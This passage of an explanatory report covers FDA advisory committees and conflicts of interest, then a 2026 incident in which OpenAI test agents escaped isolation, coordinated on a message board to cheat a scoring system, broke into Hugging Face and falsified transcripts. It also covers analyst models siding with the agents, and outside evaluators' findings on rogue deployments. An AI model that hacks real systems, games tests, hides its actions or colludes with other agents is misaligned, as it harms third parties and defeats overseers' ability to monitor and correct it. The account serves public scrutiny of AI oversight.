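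That calculation is persuasive for a patient deciding about a drug that already exists, but the threshold also affects which drugs companies choose to test. Suppose approval is worth $2 billion to a company, and a trial costs $50 million. If a useless drug must pass two trials at the usual standard, the company can expect to gain only $1.25 million from testing it, so it will not spend $100 million on the trials. With one trial and a threshold of 25 per cent, it can expect to gain $500 million for the $50 million it spends, even if it privately thinks the drug is worthless. Dying patients would then have more drugs to choose from, but approval would be weaker evidence that any of them worked.

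Congress and the FDA have also made approval faster since Peltzman and Wardell wrote. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* finds that over half of the products approved from 1980 to 2022 used at least one expedited pathway or special designation, such as the designation for rare disease drugs. The criticism that the FDA is too cautious is probably less accurate now than it was in 1973.

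In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2010) traces the FDA's power mainly to its reputation, which also limits what it can do. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that the public finds this reputation compelling because people believe that the agency has kept them safe and generally "gets it right". On this view, FDA officials try to preserve and extend the agency's reputation, whereas theories of capture predict that they will end up serving the drug companies.

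Concern for reputation gives officials a reason to be accurate, much as a scoring rule does for forecasters, but only where other people would notice a mistake. This can explain excessive caution about a drug that might kill someone. It may also explain haste near a deadline, since a missed deadline is easier to see than a rushed review.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

For difficult decisions, the FDA can convene an advisory committee of outside doctors, scientists and statisticians, with representatives of patients and consumers. The committee questions the company and the FDA's staff, almost always in public. It usually votes, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

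Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's decisions eventually matched 88 per cent of the votes. Earlier studies of other periods found disagreement rates of 22 and 28 per cent. The table shows what happened to new drugs after a vote. Its last column leaves out votes that a later vote replaced.

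| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

A third of the drugs that committees voted against eventually reached the market, but this overstates how often the FDA overruled its advisers. The median time from a negative vote to approval was almost two years, and by then the company may have had new evidence. The FDA rarely asked the committee to review any new evidence. Committees voted a second time on only eight drugs. Six of those votes changed from no to yes, and the FDA approved all eight drugs.

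Some disagreements were more direct. Advisers recommended waiting for trial results before approving the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results arrived.

High agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees does not prove that the committees change decisions. Daval and colleagues note that advisers may persuade the FDA, predict what it was going to do anyway, or sit on a committee it organised to favour the decision it wanted. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, reports suggestions that committees also give the agency political cover for controversial decisions.

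An advisory committee does not protect the FDA from blame when the agency ignores its negative vote. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, seven months after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. The agency granted accelerated approval because the drug removed a protein from the brain, which it judged reasonably likely to help patients. Daval and colleagues see the backlash as a warning that the FDA harms its reputation when it overrules advisers without adequate justification. If the same experts had advised in private, few people outside the agency would have known that it had rejected their advice.

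The FDA can avoid this embarrassment by not convening a committee. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. An earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues found that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 and 6 per cent in 2021. The pandemic and the burden of preparing for meetings may explain some of the decline, though the agency could easily hold meetings online.

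### Which financial ties go with favourable votes

Many of the people who know most about a disease have worked for companies that make treatments for it. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the declared interests of 1,379 committee members with 15,739 of their votes between 1997 and 2011. Consulting was the most common type of conflict, followed by owning shares or another stake, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016).

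Committee members with ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for approval, with odds 1.49 times those of members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, a member tied only to the company would have about a 69 per cent chance. Members who sat on advisory boards for that company alone had almost five times the odds of members with no ties, or about an 88 per cent chance in the same example. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no detectable bias.

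Pham-Kanter could not tell whether the money changed anybody's mind, because a company may invite people onto its advisory board who already like its drug. Either way, a yes vote from a committee member with this tie gives the FDA less information than one from a member without it. The result also suggests that a ban on all industry ties would remove many experts who show no bias.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found less cause for concern. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than financial conflicts did. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*,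 reports that a law that effectively excluded members with financial conflicts sharply reduced the committees' average expertise. Congress relaxed the rules in 2012.

Financial ties can also be indirect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives who are active in groups that drug companies fund.

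### Why naming a conflict can weaken candour

The usual remedy is to publish each member's interests. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that this disclosure can give members less reason to vote on the evidence.

In the model, each expert on a panel privately sees a piece of evidence and leans towards one answer because of a financial tie or other commitment. Each expert dislikes voting against that leaning. The experts cast named votes without discussing them, and the public later learns the correct answer and judges how able each expert is. An auditor knows every expert's leaning and can keep the leanings secret, publish them beside the experts' names, or publish only how many experts lean each way.

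An expert who consults for a drug company might vote for its drug despite seeing evidence that it does not work. If the drug then fails, people who know about her tie to the company will attribute the vote to that tie and learn little about her ability. People who do not know about the tie will see the vote as poor judgment.

Suppose half the experts are strong and read the evidence correctly 90 per cent of the time, while the rest do so 60 per cent of the time. Nobody, including the experts, knows who is strong. Suppose also that experts whose evidence contradicts their leaning follow the evidence one time in ten. If an expert votes with her tie and is wrong, the public's estimate of the chance that she is strong falls from 50 per cent to 49.2 per cent if the tie is known, and to 48.4 per cent if it is secret. Averaged over the outcomes she expects, following the evidence improves her reputation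 by about 0.4 percentage points if the public knows her tie and 1.5 points if it does not.

However, secrecy makes the votes harder to interpret. A vote of 8–2 for approval means little if eight members lean that way, but an outsider who does not know this may take it as strong support. Publishing the number of members who lean each way solves the problem. If eight of ten members lean towards approval and the vote is 5–5, the public can infer that at least three of the eight voted against their leaning, without knowing their names. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that this count, together with the named votes, gives the public as much information about the right answer as a full list of who leans which way.

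Publishing the count further strengthens the incentive to follow the evidence. When a panel is very large and nearly everyone votes with their leaning, the reputational reward for following the evidence is four times as large under secrecy as under naming, and five times as large when the count is published. The extra reward arises because the public knows how many members lean each way and must work out which ones from the whole pattern of votes. For some combinations of career stakes and evidence quality, publishing the count is the only one of the three policies under which experts ever vote against their leanings.

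This result is theoretical, and FDA committees differ from the model in several ways. Members discuss a drug in public before they vote, and a journalist can often find out who has worked for the company. The public may wait years to learn that an approved drug was harmful, and may never learn whether a rejected one would have worked. An auditor would also have to decide which ties count, and Pham-Kanter's results suggest counting members tied only to the applicant separately from those who also work for its rivals.

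### Federal panels since 2025

Secrecy and disclosure matter less if a politician can replace the whole panel. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., President Trump's health secretary, oversees the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He has accused both agencies' advisers and staff of being too close to the drug industry.

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, limited the service of drug company employees on its advisory committees, saying this would restore integrity to drug reviews. That September George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said he was considering ending committee meetings on individual drugs, which he called redundant and a lot of work for companies and the agency. He later appeared to back away from the idea. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies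 of seven meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024.

The FDA went against three of the seven votes, approving two drugs its advisers had opposed and rejecting one they had supported. From 2020 to 2024 it had gone against 16 per cent of votes. Seven votes are too few to establish that the rate has changed. If it were still 16 per cent, the FDA would go against at least three votes out of seven about one time in eleven.

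The agency also tried a new format it called expert panels, including one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone treatment for menopause. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research charity, told BioSpace that the organisers did not seem to want "any real difference of opinion".

FDA advisory committee meetings on individual drugs resumed on 30 April 2026 after a nine-month gap. McKenzie reported in *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* that the advisers voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca cancer drug and 7–1 for another. Sutter (2026) reported in *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled* that an FDA official had complained in March that too many committee members did not do their homework.

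In July the agency consulted a panel about peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with Kennedy's followers. The panel included experts who promote peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). It narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Rules about drug company payments would not necessarily exclude someone who had built a public reputation on a treatment.

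On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national search for new advisory committee members, saying it wanted the latest science, practical experience and fresh perspectives. Whoever runs the agency will have wide discretion over how to use these members. Sara Brenner has again been acting commissioner since 1 December, and some analysts expect no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term, according to Gardner (2026) in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*.

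Kennedy went further with the CDC's vaccine committee. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a vaccine, and since 1964 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the CDC on who should receive it. The CDC's director almost always accepted the committee's advice, and insurers then paid for the vaccines it recommended. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members, calling the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". He chose replacements, many of whom had expressed anti-vaccine views. Tirrell and Christensen (2026) point out in *CDC vaccine advisory committee meeting canceled for next week* that the committee already vetted its members carefully and required them to disclose industry ties.

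In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, Siri defends the dismissals, arguing that the former members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety and that the new group was more balanced. Critics say Kennedy replaced knowledgeable members with people who shared his views. Kevin Ault, a former member, said the new committee gave more weight to a single study that supported Kennedy's position than to dozens of other studies of hepatitis B vaccination at birth. The committee then voted to stop recommending that dose for every baby, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *New ACIP Charter Could Allow RFK Jr. to Further Restrict Vaccine Access*.

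The evidence on FDA committees partly supports Kennedy's complaint, since members tied to a single company tended to favour that company. It gives much less support to dismissing everyone, including members without such ties. When a minister picks a panel for its known opinions, the public mostly learns the minister's own views from its votes.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, suspended Kennedy's appointments and his cuts to the list of recommended childhood vaccines, and found that 13 of the appointees "appear distinctly unqualified". Retsef Levi, one of the appointees, asked how a judge could assess their qualifications. His question is fair and close to the one Hayek raised about choosing experts, but it also applies to a health secretary. Siri complains that the government never gave the court evidence of the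 appointees' experience.

The government appealed the suspension of the appointments. In October an appeals judge said he could not tell what authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. A government lawyer told the court that Kennedy wanted the committee back at work but expected another lawsuit over any new members. The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* reported that the health department began seeking nominations the same month.

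The committee has not met since December 2025. The FDA approved a new flu vaccine in August 2026, but the CDC has not recommended it. If the committee does not recommend it until January 2027, many insurers will not have to cover it fully until January 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*. Medical societies now issue their own recommendations, and insurers have continued to pay for the vaccines those societies endorse. The societies give doctors another source of expert advice, but they debate the evidence in private, whereas the federal committee met in public.

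The dispute has also made it harder to act on new evidence. Some recent research suggests that one dose of the HPV vaccine, which prevents certain cancers, may protect girls as well as two. The old committee began studying the question in 2024, but Kennedy dismissed the committee before it finished. He ordered the change to one dose himself in January 2026, and the court suspended that change. The American Academy of Pediatrics is now considering its own change. Jason Schwartz, a health policy researcher at Yale, told the Associated Press (*CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*) that doctors may distrust even federal recommendations that the evidence was already beginning to support.

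## The 2026 inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. Instead, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of the company's code. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

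In most of the earlier cases, a firm knew something that its regulator did not. In this case, OpenAI itself did not learn until a week after the attack ended that its own agents had carried it out. The company and the outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

In its own report, OpenAI gives the dates on which its staff noticed signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What happened next |
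|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents getting forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking test and found agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software server | OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
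| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the hacking test |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and realised that its agents were probably responsible |

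*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights how OpenAI learned of its role. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so while investigating its own break-in. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI staff had seen agents using a message board in late May and again on 27 June. But OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. The company repaired the weakness it had found and restarted the tests, and by the early hours of 8 July agents were on the internet again.

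Something similar had happened at the FAA, where flight-test staff knew Boeing had strengthened MCAS but key certification engineers did not. OpenAI's task should have been easier because everyone who saw the warnings worked for the same company, but the warnings looked like different kinds of problem. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. A hacking test also produces suspicious network traffic when it is working properly, which may be why the staff on call in June let it continue.

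OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may stop a test. It has also expanded its automatic monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning text they write before they act or answer. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

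That estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it knowing what the system needed to find. An alert would also have achieved little if the person who received it had let the test continue, as happened on 27 June. OpenAI has addressed this more directly with a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

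Fortune (2026) reported that within days of admitting responsibility, OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers and a public technical report. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of the break-in. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to a separate inquiry into the agents' behaviour by Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt worked for METR on contract. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

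OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which shares the title *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* with METR's report, gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the records the investigators saw came from that week. The warning in late May and the agents' later intrusion into more of OpenAI's own systems both fell outside the official period.

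The investigators agreed to answer seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had received
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid what they were doing
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the hacking test had contributed

OpenAI requested the last question. The answer was yes, because the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be hacked in the way the instructions require, and agents given these impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

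The inquiry's terms excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The investigators therefore could not assess why staff had let the test continue on 27 June, although that date fell within the period under investigation. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the public account of who knew what inside the company comes from OpenAI.

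About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The investigators could read what this model had written but could not run it. METR reports that OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just taken part in a break-in, but it meant that nobody could test how the model behaved in a similar situation.

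OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's terms. It let the investigators publish 30 of the more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in their private report, and they paraphrased some of the others. It also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text mentions a redaction. Only the investigators and OpenAI can judge how much the missing information matters.

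### Why AI did most of the reading

The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, each would contain about 1.5 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need more than twelve days to read one transcript and about 44 years to read them all.

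The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which often managed other agents. The agents searched for particular kinds of behaviour, classified messages and picked out passages for the investigators to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check closely. For some searches, the investigators did not have time to read much of what the agents had found.

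Most of the analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the agents in the attack. METR describes several errors in their work:

- One analyst left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- An early search for deception missed the fact that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later search found 96 such transcripts but still missed cases that the investigators knew about.

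The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they read. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

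The investigators had no specific evidence that an analyst had lied, but they were not confident they would have noticed a lie. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and the investigators worried that reading about this might encourage it to do so again.

The investigators could test some of the work. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so an analyst helped them build a method to estimate them. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times and compared each with the method's estimate, finding a median error of 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, which served much the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat. The investigators had no comparable set of correct answers for why an agent had joined the attack.

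METR thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI. A model from another developer would at least not have been reviewing the conduct of its own copies. Hugging Face used such a model to investigate the break-in because usage policies had blocked its attempt to have AI analyse the attack, The Record reported. The model was freely downloadable, and Hugging Face ran it on its own machines. METR's investigators also ran into OpenAI's cybersecurity filters at first, and the company switched the filters off for the inquiry.

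### What changed with fuller data

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during the visit. They received the full record of the message board only late on the last day. In their first draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to finish without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because assembling the rest would take much longer, but invited the investigators back to ask questions.

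On the second visit, the investigators tested how much they were missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

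OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. This is a sensible way to reconstruct a break-in, but it can miss an agent that planned or encouraged the work without taking those steps. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators repeated their test and matched 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions that had produced them.

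The fuller data changed their account of the incident. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. They now found that hundreds of agents had worked on large joint projects to fool the test's scoring system, and that the attack had grown out of one of these. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a name that appeared often in the messages, usually referred to an agent that was directing much of the work, not to a stage in a project as they had thought.

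They also learned on this visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. If the inquiry had ended on 31 July as scheduled, it would have missed most of this.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

OpenAI did more than the law required. It invited outside investigators while its own investigation was still under way, extended their time from two days to six, and gave them transcripts that it said were unredacted. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. It also gave the investigators about $400,000 of free computing and greatly raised the limit on how fast they could use it. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

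In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting respected researchers, but object that the company chose who investigated it and what they saw. They argue that three people could not properly examine so much material in six days. They also quote Greenblatt, who half-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

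METR took no fee from OpenAI, so it had less reason to please the company than Gujarat's auditors had to please the plants that hired them. But it still needed OpenAI's goodwill. METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. It also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, though it stands by its conclusions.

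The investigators published findings embarrassing to OpenAI, along with a long account of the weaknesses in their own work. OpenAI's control over the inquiry's scope probably mattered more than its comments on the draft, because it kept the investigators from judging how the company had handled the warnings.

The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had published its own proposal for such inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them thoroughly. They would be able to:

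- run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour
- read complete transcripts
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

For a still deeper inquiry, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see which ones caused the behaviour. The investigators would also judge whether the company's planned fixes dealt with the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. METR's work at OpenAI was close to this narrower inquiry, although the investigators could not run the main model.

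### Calls for compulsory inquiries

OpenAI could have refused to admit any outside investigators. Cotra argued after the inquiry that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer access or data. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that the public knows about such incidents only because companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have found them. Hugging Face had detected the break-in, reported it to law enforcement and found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so it might have identified the culprit without OpenAI's help. But only people inside OpenAI could see the earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

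California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that these laws may not have covered the Hugging Face incident. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

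When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR found in August that some had falsified their records, which strengthens the case that they used deception but does not settle whether they had raised the risk of catastrophe. As Arnold and Llerena point out, whether the laws require a report depends on facts that often emerge only from an investigation. Even when the laws apply, they require little more than a date and a short summary.

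In September, Arnold and Llerena called for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, modelled on the NTSB, the agency that investigates US aircraft crashes. The new body could demand documents and testimony, and bring in outside experts such as METR. They argue that no US agency now has both the authority and the expertise to do this (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real': Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency*). *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) had proposed an agency that could also order AI companies to improve their security, a power the NTSB lacks. A coalition of AI policy, safety and research groups had already asked for an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident, MeriTalk reported. Its letter of 30 July urged the Trump administration to work with independent auditors to find out how the break-in happened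 and whether existing safeguards and reporting were adequate.

With legal powers, investigators would not have to worry that a harsh report might keep them from being invited back. Those powers would also remove a disadvantage that Arnold and Llerena see in voluntary disclosure, which exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones.

Two bills in Congress would require companies to report incidents. One, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers of the most capable models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, including attempts to evade human oversight (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). If that rule had been in force and OpenAI had reported what its staff found on 27 June, the department would have known by 4 July, a week before the break-in. But the staff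 on call did not think the activity was serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have thought it worth reporting.

The FRONTIER Act would add reviews by independent verification organisations and replace the three states' safety laws. In September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Also in September, OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting and independent assessment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

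A public investigator with the power to demand evidence could have asked about the May warning and questioned the staff who let the test continue in June. But the transcripts would take one person decades to read, so the investigator would have needed AI analysts too, and enough time and staff to check their work.

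## Outside evaluators at AI companies

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in came to OpenAI afterwards. Other outside evaluators look for dangerous behaviour before it does harm, and they usually need an invitation too. The most ambitious arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. The heads of the leading companies endorsed the idea in September 2026, but by early December OpenAI and one of its assessors were arguing publicly about how much access the company had promised.

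### What four companies let METR publish

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examines the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It isn't tied to the release of any one model. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also gave it confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving.

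METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring, but METR expected such deployments to become much more robust within months.

METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company decided which of its confidential facts could be made public. None of them had the right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments.

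METR also lists ways the arrangement weakened accountability. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR flagged a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR seldom contested redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment.

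Silent withdrawal can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose eight companies join such an exercise, the evaluator finds serious problems at two, and both withdraw. Readers see six fairly reassuring results and never learn about the other two. If all eight had announced their participation at the start, readers could treat a missing result as a bad sign, as the sceptical agency did with missing pesticide tests. But fewer companies might then have joined, and METR offered the option to withdraw silently partly to keep good relations with the companies.

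A careful author would cut many weak claims whether or not they offended anyone. But an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may hold unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. As a reader commented under METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Even an honest evaluator who cares only about informing the public may decide that one embarrassing paragraph is not worth losing access to next year's models.

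A company's goodwill also affects what an evaluator learns, as when OpenAI controlled the scope of the July inquiry. METR avoided comparisons in its four-company report, so customers and investors could not use it to favor the safer company. Each company therefore had less to gain from being safer than its rivals.

Terms also vary from one project to the next. In June, a month after the four-company report, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve first. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report,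 while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the redacted material on their own. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

### Promises of employee-like access

Pressure for better terms grew after the July incident. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing the New York Times and objecting that the company had dictated the terms of the outside inquiry. Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed Anthropic in promising to let evaluators work inside the company. He said they would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

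On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter setting out what such access would require. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
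- Evaluators can describe their methods, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without going through its managers. The company may redact only certain kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit.
- The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding does not depend on avoiding them.
- Evaluators see whatever senior employees would see when doing a comparable risk assessment, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

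Some signatories run evaluation organisations, which stand to gain work and influence from such arrangements. But the conditions would also restrict these organisations, particularly the limits on payment and other business.

The White House took up outside evaluation on 29 September. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. It has four layers of checks:

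1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. If a company gives its auditor too little access, the other signatories and the public can complain, but the accord gives the auditor no legal right to more.

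### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the July incident. Korbak says OpenAI objected to the manner of these communications with METR, although the job required them.

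These accounts don't establish who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees now have more reason not to tell outside evaluators about something worrying. The three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished models. OpenAI presented the work as part of its commitments under the White House accord. The table combines the company's descriptions with terms that the AI newsletter thezvi collected.

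| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
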